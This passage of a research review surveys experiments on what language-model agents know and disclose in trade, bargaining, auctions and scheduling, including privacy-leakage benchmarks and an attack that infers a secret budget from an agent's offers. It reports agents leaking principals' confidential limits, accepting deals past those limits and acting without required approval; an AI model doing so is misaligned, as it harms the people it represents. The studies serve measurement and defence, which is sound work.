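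His other explanation is that states may be unable to commit to a bargain they both prefer. This can cause war even when neither side has private information, so disclosure wouldn't prevent it. In the example above, though, a report on the challenger's strength that the defender could verify would be enough to keep the peace.

### Information for one and information for several

It would be easy to conclude that verified disclosure always helps. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, cite two older results that explain when it does. The statistician David Blackwell showed in 1953 that a single decision-maker who chooses well can't lose from more information, because she can always ignore it. If s is a signal she sees before choosing an action a, then

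E[max over a: E[u(a) | s]] ≥ max over a: E[u(a)].

In the laptop purchase, a buyer's agent that secretly learns each shop's reservation value can offer exactly that value, 450 or 550 dollars. It then gains 150 or 50 dollars, an average of 100, compared with 75 when it had to guess.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished this private value of information from its value to everyone together. Information that others also receive can hurt a player because, although she can ignore it herself, she can't make them ignore it. Suppose two farmers know that a storm will destroy one of their harvests, but not whose. Both dislike risk, so they agree to share whatever survives. If a public forecast had named the unlucky farmer before they agreed, the other would have refused to share. Before knowing whom it would name, both farmers would have preferred to have no forecast, even though it is accurate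 and neither misuses it.

Bargaining can fail even when both traders know each other's values. If v is 600 and c is 450, they know a deal is worthwhile, but they still have to agree on how to divide the 150 gain. If they submit sealed prices, any price from 450 to 600 is an equilibrium as long as both name it. But if the shop asks for 580 and the buyer offers 470, each knowing the other could accept, the deal fails.

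### An experiment that changes only the disclosure

Erdogan and colleagues tested how much agents should know about each other's values. They used ten language models: four GPT models from OpenAI, two Gemini models from Google, two Claude models from Anthropic and two Grok models from xAI. Each model played against copies of itself, and every agent was told to maximise its own gain. The markets, rules and other instructions stayed the same while an "information card" in the prompt changed:

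| Setting | Least | Coarse | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trade:** two agents swap units of two resources over up to eight messages | Own values only | Also which resource the other prefers | Also the other's exact values |
| **Bargaining:** a buyer and a seller agree on a price in two, four or six messages | Own value or cost only | Also that a mutually profitable price exists | Also the other's exact value or cost |
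| **Auction:** three buyers and three sellers submit one sealed price each | Own value or cost only | Also the ranking of buyers' values and of sellers' costs | Also everyone's exact values and costs |

This is the kind of matched comparison called for in the first section. Here the missing item is others' payoffs, and the outcome measured is gains rather than a cooperation rate. Full disclosure is closer to common knowledge in the auctions, because the auction card states that everyone sees the disclosed numbers, while the trade and bargaining cards don't specify whether the other agent has received the same information.

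The experiment has three measures. Realised performance, W, is the quality of the final result as a share of the best possible one. Candidate quality, Q, is the quality of the best mutually acceptable offer that either agent made, even if they didn't agree on it. In an auction, Q is the gain that would result if every worthwhile pair formed by ranking the prices traded. The gap L = Q − W is the value that the agents found but didn't realise in the final result.

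In trade and auctions, quality means total gains. In bargaining, the total is v − c at any agreed price, so Erdogan and colleagues instead use a normalised Nash score, which rewards an even split:

W(p) = 4(v − p)(p − c)/(v − c)².

If the laptop is worth 600 dollars to the buyer and 450 to the shop, a price of 480 gives the buyer a gain of 120 and the shop a gain of 30. The score is 4 × 120 × 30/150² = 0.64. A price of 525 scores 1. A failed deal scores 0, and so does a deal at 450 or 600, which gives one side the whole gain.

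These are some of the average results:

| Setting | Model | Coarse | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Bargaining, six messages | GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Bargaining, six messages | GPT-5.1 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Bargaining, six messages | Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
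| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

### Finding a good deal and taking more of it

Erdogan and colleagues explain the mixed results by distinguishing value discovery, where information helps agents find a deal that creates more value, from value capture, where it helps one agent take a larger share.

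In an example market built to the study's specifications, Agent A has three units of X and one of Y, and values each X at 10 and each Y at 90. Agent B has one unit of X and three of Y, and values each X at 60 and each Y at 40. If they swap three X for three Y, A gains 240 and B gains 60, which is the highest possible combined gain. The agents can find this trade if each knows which resource the other prefers.

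Now suppose B learns A's exact values. A would give up to nine units of X for one of Y, so B can safely demand all three X for a single Y. A still gains 60, while B's gain rises to 140 and the total falls from 300 to 200. B needed only the ranking to find a trade that benefits both, so learning the exact values mainly helped it claim a larger share of the gains.

GPT-6 Sol's results fit this explanation. Under full disclosure, the number of counteroffers that raised the proposer's gain but lowered the total rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation in markets where B had more to gain from such demands. B's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the possible total, and A's fell by 22.5. GPT-6 Luna also made more of these counteroffers but still achieved higher total gains.

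The models probably responded differently partly because some had more room to improve. GPT-6 Sol already realised almost 98 per cent of the possible gains with the ranking alone, so exact values could add little. Claude Sonnet 5 realised only 72 per cent, and with exact values it made better proposals and both agents gained. When the number of resources rose from two to ten, good trades became harder to find, and full disclosure beat coarse disclosure for nine of the ten models in a test that used only six basic markets. GPT-5.1 rose from 63.8 per cent with coarse disclosure to 80.4 per cent with full disclosure.

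In the auctions, the agents' prices almost always matched the right buyers and sellers. Candidate quality stayed above 99 per cent for every model under both coarse and full disclosure. But when agents knew the exact values, sellers asked for more and most buyers offered less, so many of these pairs failed to trade. Full disclosure lowered total gains for nine models, but not for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

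Full disclosure did the most damage where even the least valuable worthwhile trade had a wide margin, and where each side could also demand the most. When that margin was narrow, several models completed more trades with full disclosure. The auctions allowed only one round, so agents whose prices just missed each other couldn't try again. Repeated rounds might well recover some of the lost trades.

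A smaller auction test with four models illustrates Hirshleifer's distinction between the private and social value of information. Sellers got a larger share of the gains when only they had exact values, and a smaller share when only the buyers did. When both sides had exact values, total gains fell for the GPT models and Grok but not for Gemini.

The bargaining results depend heavily on the measure. With four messages, full disclosure raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70 to 93.3 per cent, but lowered the average Nash score among its agreements from 0.84 to 0.24. If failed deals count as 0, the overall score falls from about 0.59 to 0.22. Because each deal created value, full disclosure is probably better for someone who cares only about total gains, but not for someone who cares about an even split.

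When there are only two messages, the splits are uneven because one agent names a price and the other can only accept or reject it. A proposer who knows the other's limit can therefore ask for nearly all the gains. GPT-5.1's sellers received 97.3 per cent of the gains when they made the offer and 0.4 per cent when they responded to one. Longer negotiations let the responder counter, and at six messages, full disclosure improved the overall score for seven of the ten models.

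Language models can also miss deals for reasons outside the theory. In one negotiation, Claude Sonnet 5 was a seller with a cost of 22.4, facing a GPT-5.1 buyer with a value of 26.6. The seller told the buyer that 25 was below its cost, and later rejected a final offer of 26, although it had written in its notes that 25 was profitable. Fearon's account would predict bluffing for a better price, but rejecting a profitable final offer is a mistake. Claude Sonnet 5 also tried to accept loss-making prices in 13 of 180 negotiations under least and coarse disclosure, and in none of the 90 under full disclosure.

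Other features of the design limit the conclusions we can draw from these results. The trade prompt tells agents that their own utility is their sole objective, and to calculate the other side's gain whenever they have exact values. Agents given a less selfish instruction might use the same information differently. All models ran with low reasoning effort. The confidence intervals don't measure how much a model's answers vary when it plays the same market again. Every market contained at least one worthwhile deal, so the experiment can't measure how much time disclosure would save by revealing that no such deal exists.

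A designer can also give the agents' exact values to a third party. Erdogan and colleagues tested a mediator, a third copy of the same model that proposed a trade for both agents to accept or reject. With full information, the mediator came close to the highest possible total gain, while agents negotiating directly in the same markets did better with coarse information than with full information. The mediator was told to maximise total gains, so its goal may explain its result as much as its information does. The experimenters also supplied the exact values. Outside a sandbox, the mediator would have to ask the agents, who might lie.

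### Two markets that leave more open

Agents in less controlled markets also have to find a counterpart before they can bargain. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), run in December 2025, Claude models traded real belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then bargained on Slack without consulting anyone. In the market whose deals were honored, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items.

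Anthropic also ran three parallel copies of the market with the same participants. In two of the four runs, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than Claude Opus 4.5. Across all four runs, an item sold for $2.68 more on average when Opus was the seller and $2.45 less when Opus was the buyer. The median price was $12. Participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was neutral. The survey also showed them their results from all four runs. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

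Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft with up to 100 customers' agents and 300 businesses' agents. A customer's agent searches for a restaurant or contractor, asks about prices and amenities, and pays for one of the proposals it receives. The customer's gain from a purchase is

U = V × F − P,

where P is the price, F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and V is twice the average price of the requested items. A customer who wants items that usually cost 20 dollars therefore gains 22 from a suitable meal at 18, but loses 18 if the restaurant lacks the required parking.

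Compared with the first section's list, the two markets leave these items open:

| Item | Project Deal | Magentic Marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Partly open: no fixed negotiation protocol | Stated: five possible actions |
| Own payoffs | Partly known from an interview of under ten minutes | Mostly known to customers' agents: requirements and usual total price |
| Others' payoffs | Open | Open: businesses' agents don't know customers' budgets, and customers' agents don't know prices at first |
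| Horizon | Open: no stated limit on offers | Open: the customer's agent decides when to pay |
| Number of players | Not clearly stated to the agents | Open: the customer's agent sees only its search results |
| Identity of players | Partly open: Anthropic didn't reveal which model represented whom | Partly open: names and descriptions, which may be false |
| Full history | Probably visible within the shared channel | Open: each agent sees only its own conversations |

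An agent can also make poor purchases when it doesn't know enough about the person it represents. In Project Deal, one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

The effect of missing information is easier to see in Magentic Marketplace, where Bansal and colleagues can calculate the best purchase for every customer. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best result when the search returned the three best-matching businesses, but the agents did worse with an ordinary text search. In a separate test with the text search, raising the number of results from 3 to 100 lowered customers' total gains by 4.3 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.

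Blackwell's result helps to interpret this fall, because a customer's agent that chose well could ignore the extra 97 names, and the businesses don't change their prices when the list is longer. The loss therefore comes mainly from how the agents handle the list, not from a strategic response to it. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept an early proposal. In another test, models chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time and the third almost never. This habit harms the customer only when a better proposal arrives later.

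Neither market had a matched condition in which agents knew others' payoffs, so we can't tell how hiding them affected the agents' results. Project Deal had hundreds of unsold items, and Anthropic's results don't show how many had a willing buyer whose agent held out for too low a price. Magentic Marketplace's results can be compared with an optimum calculated by formula, but the gap reflects the agents' mistakes as well as missing information.

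An experimenter could easily extend Anthropic's design with a fifth copy of the market that used the same interviews and models but showed every agent the lowest price each seller had said they would accept and the highest price each buyer had said they would pay. In Magentic Marketplace, an experimenter could give customers' agents every menu and amenity in advance, then in a second run also give businesses' agents every customer's value. If gains rose in the first run and fell in the second, the exact menus would have helped customers find better deals, and the exact values would have led businesses to charge more or drive customers away.

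## Keeping and leaking private information in negotiations

Erdogan and colleagues decided what each agent in their experiments learned about the other's values. Outside a sandbox, an agent has to learn these from its counterpart, which may reveal them by accident. This creates a risk for the people the agents represent, because an agent needs information about someone to bargain for them.

In her 2004 theory of contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and that passing it on is wrong when it breaks those norms. A disclosure therefore isn't wrong just because the fact is personal. Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Loose Lips*, give the example of medical data, which a patient may want a physician to have but wouldn't expect a bank's loan officer to see.

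Suppose a laptop buyer gives her agent her address and her limit of 600 dollars, and says she needs the laptop by Friday for a job interview. The shop needs the address to deliver. She gave the limit to help the agent bargain, so telling the shop would break the norm under which she shared it. The shop doesn't need to know about the interview. The deadline is a harder case, because the shop can't plan a Friday delivery without knowing she wants one, but it may charge more if it knows she can't wait.

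### Four channels

An agent can leak a buyer's price limit by stating it or hinting at it, for example by calling 590 dollars "almost more than she can manage". Its offers may also reveal the limit, even if it never mentions one. It can also pass the limit to another program that works for the same buyer, or save it in a memory that it later uses in conversations with other people.

Someone who reads only the agent's messages to the shop would miss this last channel. AgentLeak, a 2026 benchmark, covers leaks in messages between agents and in their use of tools. According to Sharma and colleagues, it has 1,000 test cases and treats leakage as a security problem, so it tests whether sensitive data can get out. Whether a disclosure is appropriate is a separate question. For example, it is appropriate to give a payment agent the buyer's card number, which it needs, but the extra copy gives an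 attacker another place to steal it from. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) cites another benchmark in which violations often occurred in the intermediate steps even when the final output looked safe.

Offers are the hardest channel to close, because an agent can't bargain without them. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, imagines a woman called Alice whose agent negotiates a health insurance premium with a secret budget of 3,000 dollars. The agent offers 2,600 dollars, then 2,850, then 2,950. Its first increase is 250 dollars and its second is 100, or 40 per cent as much. If the insurer assumes that each later increase will again be 40 per cent of the one before, the remaining increases add up to

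100 × (0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + …) = 100 × 0.4/0.6 ≈ 67.

The insurer would then estimate Alice's limit at about 3,017 dollars. Encrypting her budget doesn't prevent this, because the estimate uses only the offers.

An opponent who knows the agent's rule can do even better. In Rani's simulations, the standard agent's offer in round t is

oₜ = s + (θ − s)(t/T)ᵅ,

where s is its starting point, θ its secret limit, T the number of rounds, and α determines how quickly it concedes. Take a laptop buyer with s = 400, θ = 600, T = 5 and α = 1. Her agent offers 440 dollars and then 480. A shop that knows T and α, but neither s nor θ, sees a step of 40, adds the three remaining steps, and gets exactly 600.

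### One author or several agents

Many early simulations with language models avoided these problems because a single model wrote every character's lines. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, tested what difference this makes. They simulated the same social encounters in three ways:

- One model knew both characters' goals and secrets and wrote the whole conversation.
- A separate model played each character and knew only that character's goals and secrets.
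- A separate model played each character, but both models could see everything about both characters.

For each method, they ran 450 conversations with GPT-3.5 and 450 with Mixtral-8x7B. GPT-4 then scored the characters from 0 to 10 on how well they had achieved their goals. Scores were significantly lower when separate models had private knowledge than with either of the other methods.

The third method helps to explain the gap, because it differs from the second only in what the models know. When two characters had to find a mutual friend, separate models with full information did about as well as the single author, so missing information seems to account for the gap in that task. When the characters haggled over second-hand goods, separate models did significantly worse than the single author even with full information. The single author always had the characters reach a deal, while separate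 agents tended to leave when a deal looked unlikely. Because the single author writes both sides, its deals are poor evidence of how well it would bargain with another agent.

Zhou and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 conversations written by a single author, but this helped only a little when the model had to play one character with private knowledge.

Both models are now old, and newer ones don't always need full information, as GPT-6 Sol's trades in Erdogan and colleagues' experiment showed. Later privacy studies also give each agent its own secrets and test whether the agent keeps them.

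### Secrets that affect the deal

A secret is easier to keep when it has nothing to do with the task. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati et al., 2025) contains 200 negotiations in which private facts affect what each side wants. Between three and seven agents have up to ten rounds to agree on a single proposal. In one negotiation, the parties are planning how to connect renewable energy to the power grid. The head of a solar company is hiding that her investors will withdraw their money unless the company gets a connection within 24 months. She has to argue for a fast schedule without explaining why she needs one.

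With implicit instructions, the agents had to work out for themselves which of their facts were sensitive. With explicit instructions, the prompt listed the facts they must not disclose and the penalties for doing so. GPT-5 then read each conversation and judged whether it revealed each secret. A verbatim disclosure counted as a full leak, and a hint or an incomplete disclosure as a partial one. These are the shares of all private facts that leaked:

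| Model | Implicit: full | Implicit: partial | Implicit: total | Explicit: full | Explicit: partial | Explicit: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 25.0% | 35.1% | 5.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 10.5% | 25.2% | 35.7% | 10.1% | 21.5% | 31.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.5% | 28.0% | 39.5% | 10.5% | 22.0% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.0% | 45.0% | 56.0% | 10.2% | 40.5% | 50.7% |
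| GPT-4 | 12.6% | 48.8% | 61.4% | 8.0% | 48.0% | 56.0% |

Telling the agents what was private lowered total leakage by only 4 to 10 percentage points. GPT-5 improved the most, and its full leaks fell by half. (The paper's abstract gives 35.1 per cent as GPT-5's rate with explicit instructions, but the detailed results show that this is the implicit rate.)

Most of the leaks were partial, so a filter that searched for the exact secret would miss them. The rates of partial leaks may be too high, though, because the judge's questions contain the secret, so it may recognise hints that another negotiator would miss. For example, one question is whether a reader could infer from the conversation that a chairman has a personal financial interest in a project.

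The agents rarely reached a deal, although every task has a solution if the agents know each other's private facts. GPT-4 agents all accepted the same proposal in 13.5 per cent of tasks with implicit instructions and 9.2 per cent with explicit ones. GPT-5 agents did so in 5.3 per cent of tasks with implicit instructions, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick agents never reached full agreement. Juneja and colleagues didn't test a version without secrets, so it isn't clear how many of these failures were due to private information.

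They also scored the last proposal in each negotiation by the share of the task's conditions that it met. These scores tended to rise with leakage, which they see as evidence of a trade-off between protecting private information and meeting the conditions. But GPT-5 leaked the least and generally had the highest scores, so a more capable model may do better on both.

### Longer conversations and larger audiences

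Sharma and colleagues studied whether agents leak more as a conversation goes on. In each of their 4,410 test cases, an agent contacts another agent on someone's behalf, for example to negotiate with a landlord. The first agent has that person's profile in memory, with 147 personal facts on average. GPT-5 judged which facts were appropriate to share in each task. The leakage rate is the share of inappropriate facts that the first agent fully revealed.

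Without privacy instructions, the rate for the reasoning version of Qwen3 4B, a small open model, rose from about 1.6 per cent after one turn to 4.9 per cent after six. These figures are lower than those of Juneja and colleagues, but they measure something different. If 100 of the 147 facts about a person are inappropriate to share for a task, a rate of 4.9 per cent means about five unwanted disclosures in one conversation.

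Longer conversations increased leakage by about 40 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B but not for the reasoning version of Qwen3 8B. In six-turn conversations, leakage peaked in the first turn or two for most models, so ending a conversation early would prevent only some of the leaks.

The Qwen models leaked slightly more private information when they reasoned before answering. The 8B model's leakage rate was 2.2 per cent with reasoning and 1.8 per cent without, and the 4B model's was 4.0 and 3.6 per cent. With reasoning, the models also shared more of the facts that the tasks required (33.0 per cent compared with 27.8 per cent for the 8B model), so the additional leaks may simply come from saying more.

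Ruzzetti and colleagues studied the size of the audience. In their 562 invented workplace chats, an assistant answers a colleague's question on behalf of one member of a team of 20. The assistant's notes mix that member's preferences with private matters such as a health condition. If the notes contain three private facts and 19 colleagues can read the reply, the assistant has to consider 57 combinations of fact and reader, and revealing even one fact to one inappropriate reader is a leak.

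A test designed to isolate the effect of the audience gave models the same chats and notes but told them that either one colleague or the whole group would read the reply. In both versions, the prompt specified who should not receive the sensitive information. Six of the seven models leaked more often in the group version. The share of replies that leaked information rose from 9.9 to 23.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 14.2 to 26.7 per cent for GPT-5.5.

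Ruzzetti and colleagues then asked the models separate questions about the same chats. The Llama models often couldn't identify who was taking part, which may explain most of their leaks. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely had this problem. In most of their leaks, the model either gave a wrong answer about what was appropriate for the group or answered every question correctly. In the second case, the model apparently could tell the information was unsuitable but included it anyway.

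### What one sentence can cost

A leakage rate doesn't measure how much the person represented loses. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, addressed this with SovereignNegotiation-Bench, in which agents negotiate refunds, bills and sales for a simulated principal. The counterparty follows a script. If the agent states its principal's limit, the counterparty offers exactly that amount and refuses to improve on it. The agent's result is

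(v − r)/(v* − r),

where v is the value of the deal to the principal, r is the limit, and v* is the best value that a faithful agent could obtain. A deal at the limit scores 0 and the best possible deal scores 1.

Liu wrote a simple program that averaged 0.70 without disclosing the limit. Adding one sentence that stated the limit reduced its average to 0. Language models also disclosed their limits. In one case, a provider offered a $140 credit on a customer's bill. The customer's agent, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, asked for $165 but added that the customer would file a formal complaint if she got less than $145. The provider settled at $145.

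The 17 open-weight models disclosed the limit in 2 to 80 per cent of negotiations, depending on the model. They accepted a deal worse than the limit in 1 to 26 per cent, and all but one disclosed the limit more often than they accepted such a deal. In 48 per cent of all agreements, the agent had accepted a deal worse than the limit, acted without required approval, or disclosed something confidential. A benchmark that counted only completed deals would count these agreements as successes.

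The script is close to the worst case for an agent that states its limit. Liu notes that current language models often fail to exploit a limit they know. But the benchmark doesn't count hints or information that an opponent could infer from offers, so the agents may have revealed more than their scores show.

### What silence can cost

Disclosing some information can help an agent negotiate. Liu tested two programs that revealed almost nothing. They made steady concessions, disclosed nothing confidential, and never shared evidence such as a receipt or appealed to someone more senior. They achieved the right outcome without breaking a duty in only 13 and 15 per cent of cases, compared with 92 per cent for the program that averaged 0.70. That program shared evidence, which improved the counterparty's offers, but it also appealed refusals and asked its principal for approval, so evidence explains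 only part of the difference.

Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CalBench*, give a clearer measure of what silence costs. Five agents have private calendars with 16 slots each and must schedule five meetings, each with three of the agents. Moving an existing errand has a cost that only its owner knows. Leakage is the extent to which the other agents' beliefs about a calendar move away from even odds:

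Σ |bₖ − 0.5|,

where bₖ is an observer's estimate of the chance that slot k is taken. Before testing language models, they ran four conventional scheduling programs. These are the results when every errand costs the same to move:

| Program | What it reveals | Meetings scheduled | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSM-private | Very narrow offers | 45.8% | 0.00 |
| SD-MAP | Replies to proposed slots | 62.2% | 0.12 |
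| IMAP | The cost of every slot, to the organiser only | 100% | 12.40 |
| DSM-welfare | Broad offers | 100% | 25.05 |

The program with no measured leakage scheduled fewer than half the meetings. But DSM-welfare leaked twice as much as IMAP and did no better, so disclosing more information helps only up to a point.

The language models' results also show that what an agent withholds can matter more than how much it withholds. When errands had different costs, GPT-5.4 Mini leaked less than most models but had the least fair distribution of costs. Llama 4 Maverick leaked even less and had the fairest distribution. GPT-5.4 Mini mentioned its own costs or constraints 6.3 per cent of the time, compared with 29.2 per cent for the other models. It could have told the other agents more, because the instructions prohibited sharing exact costs but allowed agents to say that a change would be difficult.

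Zou and colleagues found no case in which a model revealed why a slot was taken, although some of the reasons were sensitive, such as an appointment at an eating disorder clinic. The task didn't require these reasons, and the prompt told agents not to share details of their errands. This result is much better than in the negotiations by Juneja and colleagues, probably because an agent can discuss a free slot without mentioning why another is busy.

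An agent can sometimes get what it needs by asking a question that reveals less. The laptop buyer's agent could ask the shop to quote a price for each delivery date. The shop would not learn that she needed Friday delivery until the agent accepted the Friday quote.

Disclosing private information can therefore serve the principal. It does so if it helps to find a better deal, she would approve of it, and a less revealing message wouldn't be enough. A benchmark that counts every disclosure as a leak can't distinguish disclosures that serve her from those that don't.

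### Remedies and their price

Several remedies reduce leakage, but usually at some cost. The rows below measure different things, so the figures are comparable only within a row:

| Remedy | Leakage before and after | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| List of secrets, GPT-4 (Juneja and colleagues) | 61.4% to 56.0% of secrets | Full agreement fell from 13.5% to 9.2% |
| Strict privacy prompt, GPT-5.5 (Ruzzetti and colleagues) | 49.0% to 9.3% of replies | Useful replies fell from 82.0% to 65.8% |
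| Step-by-step privacy check, GPT-5.5 (Ruzzetti and colleagues) | 49.0% to 12.9% of replies | Useful replies fell from 82.0% to 71.9% |
| Loyalty prompt, Qwen3.5-9B (Liu) | Fewer breaches of duty | Deals fell from 59% to 26% |
| Randomised offers (Rani) | Limit guessed in 82–83% of cases, then 33–40% | Deals fell from 97.0% to 90.4% |

Prompts prevented leaks much better in the group chats than in the negotiations by Juneja and colleagues. GPT-5.5 wrote only one reply in a chat, while the negotiating agents had to spend up to ten rounds defending positions that depended on their secrets. The strict prompt was less effective with smaller models. Qwen3 8B still leaked in 58.5 per cent of replies, down from 69.2 per cent.

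Liu's loyalty prompt, taken from an earlier benchmark called PrincipalBench, reduced breaches, but the agent lost so many deals that its overall success rate fell by 7 percentage points. Liu also tried a guard in the program's code, which blocked nearly all unauthorised agreements but had no effect on disclosure because it didn't check the messages.

Neither prompts nor message filters prevent an opponent from learning from offers. Rani's remedy adds random noise to each offer without letting it exceed the limit. The aim is differential privacy, which requires that for any two nearby limits θ and θ′ and any set S of possible offer sequences,

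P(offers in S | θ) ≤ exp(ε) · P(offers in S | θ′) + δ.

If ε and δ are close to zero, both limits produce almost the same offers, and an observer can't tell which limit produced them. But in the tested settings this guarantee is very weak. Rani's formula sets a round's ε to 1 divided by the size of the noise. The noise shrinks to 0.05 by the last round, so ε rises to 20, which allows an offer to be almost 500 million times as likely under one limit as under the other.

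The measured fall in guessing accuracy is better evidence. A guess counted as correct if it was within about 300 dollars of the true limit, which is 5 per cent of the range of possible limits. Always guessing the midpoint would succeed about 10 per cent of the time. The guessing programs were at a disadvantage because they had trained on offers without noise. Adapting one of them to the noise raised its accuracy only from 32.5 to 34.1 per cent. This is reassuring, though Rani tested it with only one type of program.

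Noise also makes deals more expensive for a buyer. The average agreed price rose from 89.0 to 90.8 per cent of the limit, or 54 dollars on a budget of 3,000. With the heaviest noise, it was 95.4 per cent. Rani counts this as an improvement because the paper measures surplus as the price divided by the limit, but a buyer's agent that pays more gives up much of the saving that secrecy is supposed to protect. Prices probably rise because sellers accept the offers that noise raises and reject the ones it lowers.

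These simulations don't show whether the protection is worth its drawbacks. The opponents never used their guesses to bargain harder, so revealing its limit didn't hurt an agent that added no noise.

A mediator that knows both sides' private information can avoid some of these problems, as in Erdogan and colleagues' trading experiment. IMAP's organiser has a similar role and scheduled every meeting, but Zou and colleagues assumed that agents report truthfully. The limits that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved also apply to a mediator when a buyer and a seller might both lie.

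Using a mediator also leaves a privacy problem, because the mediator itself learns private information. IMAP's organiser learns the cost of every slot for the other participants, although it is a participant too. A laptop buyer who tells a sales platform's mediator her price limit has to trust a company that may earn more when she pays more.

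## Not knowing who or what the counterpart is

A laptop buyer's agent may keep her price limit secret and still not know what it is bargaining with. The shop's replies could come from a sales assistant, a script or a language model. This uncertainty covers four separate questions:

- Is it a person or a machine? People often treat the two differently even when both behave in the same way.
- Which model is it? A name can help with prediction, since cooperation rates differed widely between the models that Affonso tested.
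- Does it reason as I do? Two copies of one model may choose differently if their instructions differ, while models from different companies may choose alike.
- Have I met it before? An agent can recognise a partner from earlier rounds without knowing what it is.

### A near-copy in the prisoner's dilemma

An agent has a clear reason to want to know its partner's past moves. The partner's similarity to the agent has a less clear bearing on a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because defection earns more whatever the partner does. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposing views of this case. In the paper's version of the game, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

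Suppose an agent knows that it and its partner make the same choice 95 per cent of the time. Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges each action by what it should expect if it takes that action. If q is the chance of a match, cooperating is worth 2q and defecting q + 3(1 − q), or 3 − 2q. Cooperating is therefore better when q is above 3/4. At 95 per cent, cooperating is worth 1.9 and defecting 1.1.

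Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action causes. Its choice doesn't affect its partner's, so the chance r that the partner cooperates is the same whether the agent cooperates or defects. Cooperating is worth 2r and defecting is worth 1 + 2r, so defecting is better by one point, however alike the two agents are.

Critics of the evidential argument object that it confuses evidence with influence. An agent that cooperates gets good news about its partner but doesn't change what the partner does. Similarly, a high barometer reading is good evidence of fair weather, but pushing the needle up doesn't improve the weather. The agent's final choice may also add little evidence, because an agent that already knows which way it leans has most of the evidence that the choice would provide.

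The causal argument also has an awkward result. Two copies that follow it get 1 point each, while two copies that follow the evidential argument get 2 each, and all four can predict this. A defender of the causal view can reply that the defecting copies were unlucky in their partners, since each would have got 0 by cooperating alone. This reply is less convincing if both agents run the same program on the same input with no randomness. One can't then defect while the other cooperates, so two of the outcomes that the causal argument compares are impossible.

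Kundu and colleagues consider evidential reasoning more appropriate for AI agents than for people, because two agents may use the same component to make their decisions, but they don't claim to settle which theory is right. Real copies are also less exact than the argument assumes. To be exact, they would need the same base model, surrounding software and instructions, and even then their outputs could differ because language models usually pick their words with some randomness.

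In a stag hunt, being similar to its partner can help an agent that accepts only the causal argument. A hunter who leans towards the stag can infer that a similar partner probably does too. If this raises the chance of being joined above the threshold, hunting the stag is the better choice under both theories.

### Telling a model that it faces itself

A model's name is a rough guide to how it reasons. Long and Teplica tested whether models respond to a co-player's name, using the public goods game from the first section over 20 rounds. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B. The prompt either called the co-player another AI agent or falsely gave it the model's own name. It also told each model to prioritise collective welfare, told it to maximise its own payoff, or gave neither instruction. They ran 100 games for each combination of prompts.

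Long and Teplica then repeated the experiment with reworded prompts. These are the changes in average contributions, out of 10 points a round, when the prompt gave the model's own name:

| Model | Both "collective", original prompts | Both "selfish", original prompts | Both "collective", reworded | Both "selfish", reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.53 |
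| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.83 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.63 |

With the original prompts, the false name made collective pairs less generous and selfish pairs more generous. (In one sentence, the paper reports that selfish pairs also gave less, but its table shows the opposite.) For every model except Llama 4 Maverick, a gap of 2 to 3 points already appeared in round one, before the models had any history to react to.

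Evidential reasoning could explain the selfish pairs. If a copy will match whatever a model contributes, giving everything earns more than giving nothing. But a model that cares about the group would have no reason to contribute less under the same reasoning. Long and Teplica suggest that models may expect defection from a co-player with reasoning abilities like their own. They are unsure, because the models rarely commented on playing themselves.

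The reworded prompts reduced the largest change in the table from 3.25 points to 0.63, and some changes reversed direction. Wording may not be the only reason, because Long and Teplica also stopped asking the models for their reasoning and stopped repeating the rules and the co-player's name every round. In one of the original games, Claude Sonnet 4 had complained of a "SEVENTH reminder" and described the reminders as increasingly emphasizing competition.

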